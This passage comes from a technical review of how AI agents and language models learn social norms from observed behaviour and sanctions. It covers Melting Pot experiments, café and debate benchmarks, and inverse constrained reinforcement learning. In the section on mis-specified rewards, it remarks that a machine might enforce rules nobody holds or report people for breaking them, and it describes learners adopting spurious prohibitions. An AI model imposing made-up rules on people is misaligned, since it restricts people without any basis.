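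This is the earlier formula V = S − w · v, with the ordinary reward R in place of S. It splits the weight w into P(N | h), how strongly the agent believes, given the history h, that the set of norms N is in force, and C(v), how much the agent minds breaking norm v. The inner sum runs over the norms in a set and the outer sum over all possible sets.

The agents act in an adapted version of Melting Pot, a simulator from DeepMind. Eating an apple earns a reward of 1, and every action reduces the reward by 0.01. Apples grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier, but cleaning the river earns no direct reward. An agent that spends time cleaning gives up apples, at least in the short run, so its behavior is evidence that it may be following a norm.

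Three experienced agents, in the roles of cleaner, farmer and "egalitarian", were certain of five norms. These included a ban on entering someone else's territory for apples, a duty for cleaners to clean the river once it was more than 30% dirty, and a duty for farmers to pay a cleaner. A newcomer watched them for 300 steps in each of 13 runs. It considered 31 prohibitions and 37 obligations and gave each a prior of 5%. It adopted a norm once the probability reached 95%, which required the odds to grow 361-fold. In the stop sign example, that would take five stops in a row.

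An exact calculation would require weighing every combination of the 68 candidate norms, or about 3 × 10²⁰ sets. Oldenburg and Tan instead updated the probability of each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force.

The final recall of 0.83 and precision of 0.32 imply that the newcomer adopted about 13 rules, of which about four were real. It reached these scores in 300 steps, while learners that don't model other agents' plans have needed millions.

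Some of the extra rules followed logically from real ones. If cleaners must clean a river that is more than 30% dirty, they must also clean one that is more than 40% dirty, and the candidate list contained six such weaker versions of the cleaner's duty. An exact calculation could explain the cleaning by the 30% rule alone, but updating each rule separately counts the same cleaning as evidence for all seven. The weaker versions lower the measured precision but require nothing extra from an agent that already follows the real rule.

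Other rules came from regularities unrelated to norms, and following them can do harm. A robot that adopted the supposed ban on moving while the river is more than 55% dirty would stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

The number of spurious rules barely depended on how many real norms were in force. With one norm, the average precision was 0.06 and the average recall 0.57, which works out to about nine spurious rules. With all five, there were again about nine. This suggests that most of the spurious rules reflected the environment and the agents' ordinary habits, which would be there in any population.

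The learner's average confidence of 0.4 in the farmer's duty to pay probably reflects how hard the duty was to fulfill. As a simplified example, suppose the learner assumes that farmers pay on time in 90% of cases if the duty exists and 10% if it doesn't, but the cleaner is so hard to catch that even a willing farmer pays on time in only 40% of cases. Four payments in ten attempts would then lower the learner's odds for the duty by a factor of 81. If the learner assumed 40% instead of 90%, the same record would raise the odds by a factor of about 22. Oldenburg and Tan conclude that better learners should distinguish a failure to comply from the absence of a norm.

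### If most agents were selfish

The method assumes that norms are shared, and that other agents plan competently and act as if they were certain of them. Oldenburg and Tan admit that this may be inaccurate, but it means the learner doesn't have to infer what everyone else believes. The main experiment was designed so that these assumptions held for the three experienced agents.

Their settings allow a rough test of what would happen in a more selfish population. In a simplified case, an agent is next to a forbidden apple, and the only things that matter are the apple, worth 1, and the penalty for the violation, also 1. Under the learner's Boltzmann model, an agent with no norm takes the apple 73% of the time. An agent that accepts the norm takes it half the time, because the gain and the penalty cancel out. Each apple left alone therefore multiplies the odds of the norm by 1.86, and each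 apple taken multiplies them by 0.68.

The learner's belief in the norm will therefore grow in the long run only if agents leave at least 38% of the forbidden apples. If a fifth of the agents always obey and the rest always take the apple, the belief falls toward zero. Yet the obedient fifth are strong evidence of a norm, because a selfish agent that made no mistakes would never leave an apple within reach. The learner doesn't treat them as strong evidence because its model predicts that an agent with no norm would leave 27% of the forbidden apples by chance.

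The threshold depends on parameters that the experiments held fixed. If choices were five times as sharp, the threshold would be 14%, and the learner would find the norm. If agents minded a violation twice as much, the threshold would be 50%. Oldenburg and Tan's definition of a norm allows for occasional violations, but their update has no separate term for agents who ignore the norm. Cranefield and colleagues' compliance rate could serve as that term if the learner could estimate it.

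The assumption that agents plan competently is also stronger than it sounds, because the learner has to predict what a competent selfish agent would do. In the experiments, the learner used the same planning method as the agents it watched, so its predictions were about as good as they could be. Outside a simulation, the learner could easily misjudge how far ahead people look. Apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, so a patient but entirely selfish agent might leave some unpicked to have more later. A learner that expected less patience could mistake this for obedience to a rule against emptying the orchard.

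Norms may also differ between groups. The candidate list could handle different duties for cleaners and farmers because their appearance showed their role. Groups without visible markers are harder to handle, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) poses the research question of whether a learner can detect them at all.

Oldenburg and Tan come closest to contaminated demonstrations in an experiment with successive generations of agents. Six agents had limited lifetimes, and a newcomer replaced each one that died and had to learn the norms from the others. A ban on picking too many apples survived even when lifetimes lasted only 50 steps. Obligations died out, and even lifetimes of 600 steps did not reliably preserve them. Every ten steps, the agents redrew the set of norms they would follow, which may explain the loss, since they could abandon a duty halfway through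 and leave the others with less to learn from. These lapses came from uncertainty rather than greed, but they still erased norms that some agents had once followed.

The opposite error also occurred when three agents started with no established norms and learned only from each other. They converged on shared norms because they assumed such norms existed, and many of these norms served no purpose. The ban on moving while the river was more than 55% dirty was among the most common. *Multi-Agent Norm Perception and Induction in Distributed Healthcare* (2024), which applied a similar method to medical data, warns that agents may learn "nonfunctional or even irrational" norms and adds an external check against practice.

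Oldenburg and Tan varied how many norms were in force, from none to all five, and how long agents lived. For each norm, either all three experienced agents were certain of it or none followed it, and no run added an agent that knew the norm and broke it for gain. The recall of 0.83 therefore applies to demonstrators who were all trying to comply. The experiments also used a single environment and no punishment, the learner could see everything, and the real norms were always among the candidates it considered.

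## Sanctions as evidence of which actions are violations

A sanction is a visible penalty or expression of disapproval, such as a honk at a driver who rolls through a stop sign. Without sanctions, a learner has to infer norms from how often people comply and what they give up by complying. Sanctions add evidence of how other people judge an act, so the learner doesn't have to conclude that rule-breaking is permitted just because it is common.

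At the empty junction, 40 of 50 drivers rolled through. Suppose that other road users honked at 10 of those 40 and at none of the drivers who stopped. If a violation of a norm has a 25% chance of drawing a honk and any other approach has a 2% chance, this pattern of honks is about 30 million times more likely with a norm of stopping than without one.

The honks would not outweigh the rolling for the learner in the previous section, which assumed that nearly every driver under a norm would stop and so counted the rolling against the norm by a factor of 10²¹. The honks can outweigh it only if the learner allows for drivers who ignore the rule, as Cranefield and colleagues do with a compliance rate. If the learner gives every possible rate equal prior weight, the 50 approaches count against the norm by a factor of only about 10, and the honks easily outweigh them.

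Sanctions also depend on violations. At the busy junction everyone stops, so nobody gets honked at and the learner gets no evidence from sanctions. Violations distort estimates based on frequencies, but they also lead to the sanctions that a learner can use as evidence.

### Searching for what came before the sanction

Around 2010, researchers in multi-agent systems wrote programs that searched a log of events for whatever tended to precede a sanction. This method suits prohibitions, because the forbidden act is in the log. Obligations are harder to identify, because the sanction follows something that didn't happen. If a waiter shouts at a diner for not tipping, the log records that the diner ordered, ate, paid and left, but has no entry for the missing tip.

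A program can find the missing event by comparing visits that ended in shouting with visits that ended peacefully. It finds what the first group shares, such as paying and then leaving, and looks for the same events in the second. If most of the peaceful visits with those events have a tip between paying and leaving, tipping becomes a candidate obligation. If several candidates fit the log equally well, the program can ask another agent which one is real. The method requires knowing beforehand which events are sanctions. It also requires sanctions to keep occurring, since a program that regularly rechecks its norms will drop tipping once the waiters stop complaining.

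### A classifier trained on punishments

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster et al., 2021) trains neural networks to predict disapproval. In its simulations, agents can zap each other with a beam that freezes the target for 25 steps, and a second hit soon afterward takes 10 points from the target. Whenever one agent has another in range, the system records the scene and labels it as disapproval if the agent zaps and approval if it doesn't. Each agent trains its own classifier on the whole group's records. It then receives a bonus for zapping where its classifier predicts disapproval, and a penalty twice as large for zapping elsewhere.

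Counting silence as approval is risky if most violations go unpunished. A classifier trained on the raw counts from the stop sign would give rolling a 25% chance of a honk and, with a cutoff of 50%, class it as approved. Vinitsky and colleagues instead give zaps and non-zaps equal total weight in training. With that weighting, rolling would score 57% and stopping 0%, so the classifier would class both correctly. But it would also class any action that is zapped more often than average as disapproved, whatever the reason for the zaps, and agents in these games also zap each other to compete for food.

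One game has 16 agents that plant and eat berries of three colors. Each color grows faster the more of it there is, so the group does best by settling on one. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Groups with the classifier came closer to planting a single color and earned more on average than groups without it. Some groups with the classifier settled on blue, which no agent prefers, because the classifier amplifies whatever pattern of punishment arises early. The experiment shows that agents can learn what their group punishes, but not whether they would recover an intended norm, because nothing in the game makes one color correct.

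When the classifier works, it can also remove the evidence it learns from. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training it after 50 million steps. When they let it keep training in a second game, about cleaning up pollution, the group's earnings rose early and then fell. One explanation they offer is that once agents give up a punished act, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops labeling it as disapproved.

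### Fifty arbitrary rules

In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the correct answer is one of 50 hidden rules for a simulated café, which are arbitrary so that a language model can't recall them from its training. A newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. When any agent breaks the rule, a red X immediately appears on it in full view. At least one background agent ignores the rule and takes the shortest path, so there is always something to punish. The newcomer earns 10 points for each of its two goals and loses 20 for each violation. It keeps a written guess about the rule and takes its last guess into the test episodes, where it can't revise it.

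The table shows joint success (finishing the task with no violations) on the familiar floor plan:

| Type of norm | Example | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% |
| Procedure | Move only on even-numbered turns | 48.5% | 45.5% | 100% |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 88% |
| Allocation | Each group uses its own door | 30.3% | 48.5% | 67% |
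| All | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 88% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 24.0%, and none of the four smaller open models exceeded 3.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 90.7% when told the rule.

In the human column, Li and colleagues report only the best performance on each norm, because they wanted to confirm that people could solve the tasks. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people tried each norm. The typical participant may have done much worse than the best one, so the gap between 88% and 55.3% doesn't measure how far models are behind people.

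A conventional reinforcement learner did badly when it received sanctions mainly as penalties. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one version achieved 98.3% task success. With them, its task success fell to 16.0%, while joint success rose only from 8.7% to 12.7%. The penalized learner waited on about 55% of its steps and did nothing but wait in a fifth of the test episodes. It had apparently learned that moving was dangerous without learning which moves the rule forbade.

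### Learning from other people's punishments

Li and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol score every written guess against the true rule to see which events the language models learned from. The stronger models' guesses got better over the first 50 steps and then mostly stopped improving, even though the models kept breaking the rule and being penalized. Guesses improved most after a model's own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after other agents complied.

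In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred a rule that nobody may move within six squares of an agent from another group. Between steps 40 and 96, other agents made 173 such moves without being penalized. The environment penalizes every violation, so any one of these moves was enough to refute the rule, but the model kept the rule until one of its own moves was penalized.

Part of this asymmetry may come from how the models received the evidence. Models read about their own penalties in the prompt's text, while other agents' penalties appeared only as marks in the image. A model that reads text better than images would learn more from its own mistakes. This difference in format can't easily explain the 173 moves, because they involved no marks that a model could have overlooked. Most human participants said they relied on watching others or on both kinds of evidence.

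The models' final guesses also contained many rules that didn't exist. Of the rules Claude Opus 5 wrote down, 43% were neither in force nor implied by the real rule, and another 29% repeated its task instructions. In one case it described a queuing rule correctly, then added an exit route and several no-go areas. Oldenburg and Tan's learner, which had no sanctions to learn from, also inferred spurious rules. A red X rules out some explanations but doesn't show which feature of the move was wrong.

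Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. Training it to judge whether another agent's move broke the rule raised its accuracy on that task from 53.4% to 79.9%, but its joint success in the full environment stayed at zero. Also training it to choose permitted moves raised joint success to 13.7%, or seven of 51 test episodes, but its guesses still barely changed in response to what happened to other agents. A larger model might have gained more.

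### Enforced rules and personal habits

A newcomer that copies everything people do will pick up their habits along with their norms. Sanctions should help it tell the two apart, because nobody gets punished for lacking a habit. When Li and colleagues gave the background agents an extra habit, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its perfect score on only two of the eight norms, both bans on using a particular door. In one case, the model took the other agents' habit of pausing after every move as evidence of rules about queuing and right of way. The test was favorable because the model had already mastered all eight norms.

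The results were much worse in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which placed a newcomer in a group of language models debating exam questions. Every message had to obey a hidden rule, such as including a lightning symbol or writing "plok" in place of "therefore". If the newcomer broke the rule, the other agents withheld their reasoning and replied only "No response." A newcomer that had only a memory of past debates rarely learned the rule, even when it ran on a version of Claude Sonnet. The researchers then added a module that edited the newcomer's messages to fit the group's norms. With Gemma 4 31B, the best model tested in that role, the messages followed the rule about 69% of the time.

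In the next experiment, the background agents also had individual habits that nobody enforced. Modules that followed the rule better tended to copy more of these habits, and many modules copied habits more often than they followed the rule. One module wrote that every message must contain a lightning symbol, a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", although only the lightning symbol was compulsory.

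Copying everything is a sensible precaution when it has no drawback and leaving something out could lead to exclusion. To give copying a drawback, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words and introduced long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. Preschoolers copy fewer pointless actions in such cases, but the modules didn't adapt in this way. With Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy on the questions and compliance with the rule fell by more than half, which Wynn and colleagues take as evidence of indiscriminate imitation.

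That conclusion is too strong for one of the four modules, which was instructed to make the message consistent with the communication patterns in past transcripts. This is close to an instruction to copy habits. Modules built to attend to the refusals copied habits somewhat less, but they still mixed habits with rules.

The two benchmarks also differ in how much a newcomer can learn from a sanction. In the café, a red X appears right after the offending move, whoever made it. In the debates, every background agent complies, so the newcomer never sees anyone else punished, and the refusal doesn't indicate what was missing from its message. The models that edited messages were also weaker than GPT-5.6 Sol. Either difference could explain why habits caused much more trouble in the debates, and neither experiment tests them separately.

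### When enforcement is imperfect

Both benchmarks punish every violation, so an unpunished act is always a permitted one. On real roads, where some violations go unpunished, a learner that relied on this would mistake those violations for permitted acts, which is the error that sanctions were supposed to prevent. If the café had punished only 1% of violations, there would have been about an 18% chance of 173 violations in a row going unpunished, and it would have been more reasonable for GPT-5.6 Sol not to revise its judgment.

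Even rare punishment is informative if it follows violations clearly more often than other acts. If drivers honk at 25% of violations and 2% of other acts, a learner needs to see about seven rolling stops, on average, to favor a norm against them by 20 to 1. If the rates are 3% and 2%, the learner needs about 1,350. Both figures assume that the learner knows the rates.

Punishment of harmless acts is harder to correct for. An impatient driver may honk at someone who stops at an empty junction. If drivers are honked at more often for stopping than for rolling through, the learner will conclude that stopping is the violation. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that drivers also honk to warn each other of danger. Their simulations include zaps fired for selfish reasons, but there is no intended norm, so the resulting errors can't be counted. The two language-model benchmarks leave out mistaken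 punishment. A learner can't solve the problem by ignoring sanctions for acts that hurt nobody, because many real norms, like all the arbitrary ones in these benchmarks, forbid acts that would otherwise be harmless.

None of the three experiments tests biased enforcement. If police pull over only out-of-town cars for rolling through stop signs, the record of sanctions looks the same as if the rule applied only to visitors. The learner can't safely assume that every rule applies to everyone, because seven of Li and colleagues' 50 norms depend on an agent's social group, and in their café a learner would be right to infer a separate rule for each group. To recognize bias, the learner needs evidence other than the sanctions, such as the text of the law.

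A sanction may also arrive too late to appear in the recording, as when a traffic camera catches a violation and the fine is mailed weeks later. Vinitsky and colleagues avoid this by having agents take on the color of the berry they last planted, so the evidence stays visible until someone responds to it. They compare this to a child who still has chocolate on their face after stealing a cookie. By contrast, a car that has rolled through a stop sign looks like any other car a minute later. Neither language-model benchmark includes delayed sanctions.

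Vinitsky and colleagues tested a more private form of sanctioning by training each classifier only on the punishments its own agent observed. In the pollution game, these groups earned more than groups without a classifier but less than groups that shared every sanction, possibly because each agent had far fewer examples to learn from. In the café, all sanctions are public. In the debates, the only sanctions the newcomer sees are the refusals it receives, but it receives one every time it breaks the rule.

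## Norms as constraints and the effect of demonstrators who break them

When there are no sanctions to observe, the main evidence of a norm is what people give up to follow it. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) uses this evidence to infer constraints, which are limits on permitted situations and actions. The learner starts with a reward function that covers everything the demonstrators want apart from the norm, then looks for a constraint that would explain why they collect less reward than they could.

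*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two bridges to a goal, the faster of which has a lion on it. A learner that doesn't know about the lion sees an experienced traveler take the slower bridge and concludes that the faster one is off limits. The learner doesn't need to know why, so the same reasoning would work for a bridge closed by law.

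In the earlier formula, V = S − w · v, the learner already knows S and treats w as infinite, so no gain can justify a violation. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that researchers assume a known reward to avoid the ambiguity between norm and self-interest. In the stop sign example, the learner is told exactly how much drivers dislike waiting.

### The smallest constraint that fits

Many of these methods use a likelihood from Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019). It extends the Boltzmann-rational model from single choices to whole trajectories. A trajectory τ that respects the set of constraints C has the probability

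P(τ | C) = exp(β · r(τ)) / Z(C),

and a trajectory that breaks any of them has a probability of zero. Z(C) is the sum of exp(β · r) over all the trajectories that C permits. Banning a tempting trajectory takes a large term out of this sum, which makes every remaining trajectory more probable. The best constraints therefore ban as much tempting behavior as possible without banning anything that the demonstrators did.

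At the empty junction, stopping is 1.386 units worse than rolling through. With β = 1, rolling contributes 1 to the sum and stopping contributes 0.25, so unconstrained drivers stop 20% of the time. A ban on rolling cuts the sum from 1.25 to 0.25 and raises the probability of stopping to 100%. Each observed stop therefore multiplies the odds of a ban by 5, and ten stops multiply them by nearly 10 million.

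The stops at the busy junction again provide almost no evidence, so ICRL copes well with compliance that self-interest would have produced anyway. But it can miss real constraints that nobody is tempted to break. In a simulated grid, Scobee and Sastry's algorithm never found a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because a traveler heading for the bottom right corner had no reason to make that move.

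Likelihood alone would favor banning everything the demonstrators happened not to do. To avoid this, Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time. Their algorithm calculates how often an unconstrained traveler would encounter each candidate, such as a particular square or move. It discards any candidate that appears in a demonstration and adds the remaining one that the traveler would encounter most often. It stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and observed behavior.

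They also tested the algorithm on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. They first learned a reward from walks across the empty floor, to capture what the volunteers wanted apart from avoiding the obstacle. The algorithm then located the obstacle but also marked three clear squares as blocked. A norm would have been a harder test than an obstacle, because people can break a norm.

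Checking every candidate is impractical when situations vary continuously, as they do for a walking robot. Anwar and colleagues replace the list with a neural network ζ(s, a), which outputs a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (permitted) for each situation and action. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The learner trains a policy to collect as much of the known reward as it can while avoiding what ζ currently forbids.
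2. It compares the policy's trajectories with the demonstrations. It lowers ζ for actions that the policy takes more often than the demonstrators do, and raises ζ for actions that the demonstrators take more often.

Another term pushes ζ toward 1 everywhere, so that the learner forbids no more than necessary. In each round, the policy may find another high-reward route that the demonstrators avoided. The learner then forbids that route too, and the rounds continue until the policy behaves like the demonstrators.

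Anwar and colleagues taught a simulated four-legged robot not to back up too far, and then applied the learned constraint to two robots with different bodies or goals. Both performed about as well as robots given the true constraint. Two simpler methods also prevented violations, but the robots earned less reward than if they had ignored the constraint, apparently because the constraints learned by these methods were too broad.

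### What one violation does

The likelihood of a set of demonstrations is the product of their individual probabilities, so a single zero makes the whole product zero. Even after ten stops have favored a ban on rolling by 10 million to 1, one driver who rolls through rules out the ban. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that their algorithm can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, and that it may otherwise select a less restrictive one. They suggest relaxing this requirement in future work.

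In Anwar and colleagues' version, a single violation no longer destroys the constraint, because ζ never reaches exactly zero. But the learner copies the demonstrators' violation rate, because the second training step balances only when the policy behaves as they do. In a simplified case with just the one junction, if 5% of drivers roll through, the learner keeps raising ζ for rolling until its own policy rolls through 5% of the time.

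A more direct repair is to let the norm itself predict some violations, as Cranefield and colleagues' compliance rate does. Suppose that the known reward predicts violations on 60% of trips if no norm exists, and the learner assumes that people who have the norm still break it on 5% of trips. After 100 trips with k violations, the log-likelihood ratio in favor of the norm is

k · ln(0.05 / 0.60) + (100 − k) · ln(0.95 / 0.40).

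Each violation subtracts about 2.48 log units and each lawful trip adds about 0.865, where one log unit multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The table compares this with a hard constraint and with a learner that picks whichever violation rate fits best:

| Violations in 100 trips | No violations allowed | 5% allowed | Best-fitting rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +92 | +86 | +92 |
| 5 | ruled out | +70 | +70 |
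| 26 | ruled out | −0.6 | +24 |
| 55 | ruled out | −98 | +0.5 |

The learner that allows a 5% violation rate gives the norm a probability near 1 when the data contain five violations and near 0 when they contain 55. A hard constraint would have ruled the norm out even with five. The learner switches to rejecting the norm at about 26 violations, a threshold that depends as much on the assumed 5% as on the data.

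A flexible violation rate avoids the false certainty at 55 violations, but half a log unit is almost no evidence. Even that slightly overstates the case for the norm, because a norm with no limit on violations can fit any data at least as well as no norm. When people violate a norm nearly as often as they would without it, their choices contain little information about it, and a more tolerant likelihood doesn't add any.

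### Robots that learn from violators

Liu and colleagues' benchmark tests four algorithms on demonstrations that contain violations. One is Anwar and colleagues' maximum-entropy method, and another is a variational method that learns a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single one. The other two, an adversarial method and a classifier-based method, train a network to tell demonstrations from the learner's behavior and treat the differences as forbidden.

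In the main environment, a simulated two-legged robot called Half-Cheetah earns reward for the distance it covers. It moves more easily backward than forward, but the constraint forbids it from going more than three units behind its starting point. To create violations, the researchers made the artificial demonstrators take random actions. They prepared datasets in which 20%, 50% or 80% of trajectories contained a violation.

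As this share rose, the learned policies broke the constraint more often and earned less reward before doing so. The adversarial method and the classifier were especially vulnerable. The maximum-entropy method was the most robust, but its performance fell sharply at 80%. Liu and colleagues conclude that researchers still have to find a method that can withstand violations by demonstrators.

The most robust method was not the safest to begin with. The table shows how often the learned policies broke the constraint when every demonstrator had obeyed it:

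| Simulated robot | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0% | 47% | 40% | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 58% | 73% | 39% |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% | 7% |
| Swimmer | 42% | 84% | 88% | 59% |

Across the five robots, the maximum-entropy method averaged 44%, the highest of the four methods. These figures vary a lot between training runs, but they show that even with uncontaminated data and a known reward, a learner may not recover a limit as simple as "don't go past this point". In a small grid where the learned constraints could be inspected, most were larger than the true ones, although most of the policies matched the demonstrators well.

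The benchmark also includes highway driving, where the surrounding cars follow recorded human trajectories but the demonstrators are again artificial. The researchers had to choose limits that an agent could keep, so they set the minimum gap at 20 meters. The common advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front would require about 60 meters at the average speed, but an agent given the 60-meter rule kept leaving the road to maintain the gap.

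### Violations for gain would be harder

A demonstrator that takes random actions breaks constraints by mistake, so the benchmark provides little evidence about violations for gain. Its measure of contamination also obscures the difference between the two, because it counts a 1,000-step Half-Cheetah trajectory with one forbidden step the same as one that spends most of its time in the forbidden area.

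Suppose a dataset contains 100 car trips, each past ten empty junctions with stop signs. On 20 trips the driver stops every time, and the other 80 trips each contain a violation. If those 80 drivers each miss one sign by accident, they roll through 80 of the 1,000 junctions, or 8%. Under the known reward, drivers with no norm would roll through 80%, so the evidence for a norm is still overwhelming. If the 80 drivers are instead in a hurry and roll through every junction, the overall rate is 80%, exactly the same as with no norm. Both datasets are 80% contaminated by the benchmark's count, but a learner that uses the overall rate could recover the norm only from the first.

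Because deliberate violations are more common when demonstrators gain more from them, the learner may also infer a narrower rule, such as "stop unless it takes more than three seconds", which fits the data better than the law does. Random mistakes don't create such an exception, because they are about as common when stopping causes a short delay as when it causes a long one.

Yet the same pattern could help a learner that accounts for it, because stopping rates at different delays can reveal a norm's weight. If the same drivers commit most of the violations, a mixture model may separate them from the rest. Neither approach works if the likelihood rules out the norm after a single violation.

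### Soft constraints, confidence and several tasks

A soft constraint limits violations on average instead of forbidding each one. In *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues (2022) compare a hard limit of three units of energy on every trip with a soft limit of three units on average over all trips. One reason they mention for preferring the soft limit is that demonstrators may commit violations.

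Their learner assigns a cost to each action and sets a fixed limit on the average total cost. It repeatedly trains a policy that stays within this limit, then raises the costs of actions its earlier policies took while keeping the demonstrators' average within the same limit. In four small simulated tasks, the average squared error of the learned constraint was between 0.02 and 0.08, compared with 0.11 to 0.27 for Anwar and colleagues' method.

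A budget allows some violations without treating them as wrong. Suppose the budget is 0.05 per junction and a violation initially has a cost of 1, but drivers roll through without stopping 20% of the time. To keep these drivers within the budget, the learner has to lower the cost to 0.25. Its own car can then also roll through 20% of the time. An operator could make the car always stop by cutting the budget to zero after training, but would have to know that the norm allows no exceptions, which is part of what the learner was supposed to find out.

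Gaurav and colleagues suggest that if the demonstrators are bad at their task, the method would instead learn "alternative constraints" under which the bad demonstrations become optimal. For example, if a clumsy driver always takes corners too slowly, the learner might infer a speed limit that doesn't exist.

*Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) addresses a shortage of demonstrations. Its method lets a user choose a level of confidence, such as 90%, that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one. With few demonstrations, the method has to forbid a lot to reach that level, and the resulting policy earns little reward. More demonstrations allow a looser constraint, and the method shows whether there are enough to reach both the desired confidence and the desired performance.

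This guarantee assumes that all the demonstrators obey the constraint. If some don't, the learner can mistake their violations for evidence that the behavior is acceptable. As a simplified example, suppose the learner estimates the share of people who consider rolling acceptable. It initially treats every share as equally likely, then counts each of the 40 rolls at the empty junction as one vote in favor. It would end up about 90% confident that at least 95% of people find rolling acceptable.

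A third approach uses several tasks, each with its own known reward, to learn a single constraint that all the demonstrators share. Kim and colleagues published this method in 2023, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) builds on it. Kim and colleagues found that learning from several tasks produces tighter constraints than learning from one. For example, a delivery driver may avoid a street because no customer lives there, but if taxi drivers and commuters use it, the learner has no reason to forbid it.

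Demonstrations from several tasks help separate a norm from the habits of one job, but the violations remain in the data. If delivery drivers roll through stop signs because they are paid per parcel, adding commuters who stop will dilute the drivers' influence. But commuters with time to spare give up less by stopping, so each of their stops is weaker evidence of a norm than a delivery driver's would be.

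Even with perfectly safe demonstrators, the learned constraint may not be the rule they had in mind. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that these methods recover both the violations and every situation in which a violation has become unavoidable. A car traveling at 50 km/h ten meters from a stop sign has not yet broken the rule, but it can no longer stop in time, so demonstrators avoid that situation. The learned constraint therefore depends on the car's brakes, and it could be wrong for a truck even though the law is the same.

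Recent work relaxes other assumptions. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026) learns collision avoidance without examples of unsafe behavior, which is a different problem from learning when unsafe examples are mistaken for safe ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not require an optimal demonstrator, but it looks for a set of possible rewards rather than a constraint. A demonstrator can also collect a lot of reward by breaking the rules.

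### If the known reward is wrong

ICRL attributes any reward that demonstrators forgo to a constraint. If the assumed reward leaves out something the demonstrators care about, the learner will mistake an ordinary preference for a norm. For example, suppose a driver takes the coast road for the view, which adds ten minutes to the trip. A learner whose reward counts only travel time would conclude that the highway is forbidden.

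Yang and Sibai describe the same error in robotics. Their learner assumes that demonstrators follow a known controller except where safety requires something else. If a demonstrator departs from the controller for any other reason, the learner marks the safe places that the demonstrator avoided as unsafe. Yang and Sibai call the result conservative, which is fair for a robot that avoids some harmless places. The error is more harmful with social norms, because a machine could start to enforce rules that nobody holds, or report people for breaking them.

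A modest error in the learner's estimate of the reward can produce strong evidence for a norm that doesn't exist. Suppose there is no norm, and people take some action on 60 of 100 trips because of their preferences alone. A learner that overestimates the action's appeal predicts it on 80 trips. A norm would explain the shortfall of 20, so if the learner can fit the violation rate to the data, it favors a norm by about 35,000 to 1. More data makes this false evidence stronger.

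Underestimating the temptation has the opposite effect. If a norm has reduced violations from 60% to 20%, but the learner's reward predicts 20% without any norm, the learner will have no reason to infer one. Allowing for violations doesn't help with either error, because both come from comparing the demonstrations with predicted self-interested behavior. Scobee and Sastry's walks across the empty floor are a better safeguard because they show what people do without the constraint.

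### Whether plain IRL is enough

In response to this line of work, Hugessen and colleagues (2024) argue that plain IRL may be enough. This is plausible partly because a constraint can be rewritten as a penalty. Liu and colleagues show in their survey that a policy that maximizes reward r under a limit on cost c also maximizes r − λ · c for a suitable multiplier λ. If r is known, a learner could keep it fixed and use plain IRL to estimate the penalty.

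The neural network ζ in Anwar and colleagues' likelihood is already close to this, because multiplying exp(r) by ζ is the same as subtracting a penalty of −ln ζ from the reward. If drivers roll through the empty junction 20% of the time instead of the 80% expected from self-interest alone, the best-fitting ζ for rolling is 1/16. This gives a penalty of 2.77, which is the norm weight w from the earlier formula.

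If a norm is modeled as a penalty instead of a hard constraint, demonstrations that violate it no longer have zero likelihood. Violations instead lower the estimated penalty, which is 4.33 when 5% of drivers roll through and zero when 80% do. But as in the earlier detour example, a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty, whereas a hard constraint holds however large the gain.

A designer could combine the two by using IRL to find actions that carry an unexplained penalty and then banning those actions outright. This would turn a norm that people follow 80% of the time into one that the machine always follows. The designer would still have to decide how large a penalty must be to indicate a norm.

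## Mixtures of norm-following and self-interested demonstrators

Most constraint learners treat their demonstrators as one population with one violation rate. But if the ten stops recorded at the empty junction all came from law-abiding drivers, a learner that could identify those drivers could learn the norm from them. A mixture model is meant to identify such drivers. It assumes that each demonstrator belongs to one of a few unobserved types, each with its own reward function or compliance rate.

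Take a new set of drivers at the empty junction. Norm-followers make up 30% of them and stop 90% of the time. The other 70% are self-interested and stop 10% of the time. A camera films each driver on three visits, and one driver stops on two of them. A follower would do this with probability 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.243, and a self-interested driver with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027. Multiplying by the share of each type gives 0.073 and 0.019, so this driver is a follower with probability 0.073 / (0.073 + 0.019), or 0.79. The same calculation covers every possible record:

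| Stops in three visits | Drivers per 1,000 | Probability of being a follower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 511 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 178 | 4.5% |
| 2 | 92 | 79% |
| 3 | 219 | 99.7% |

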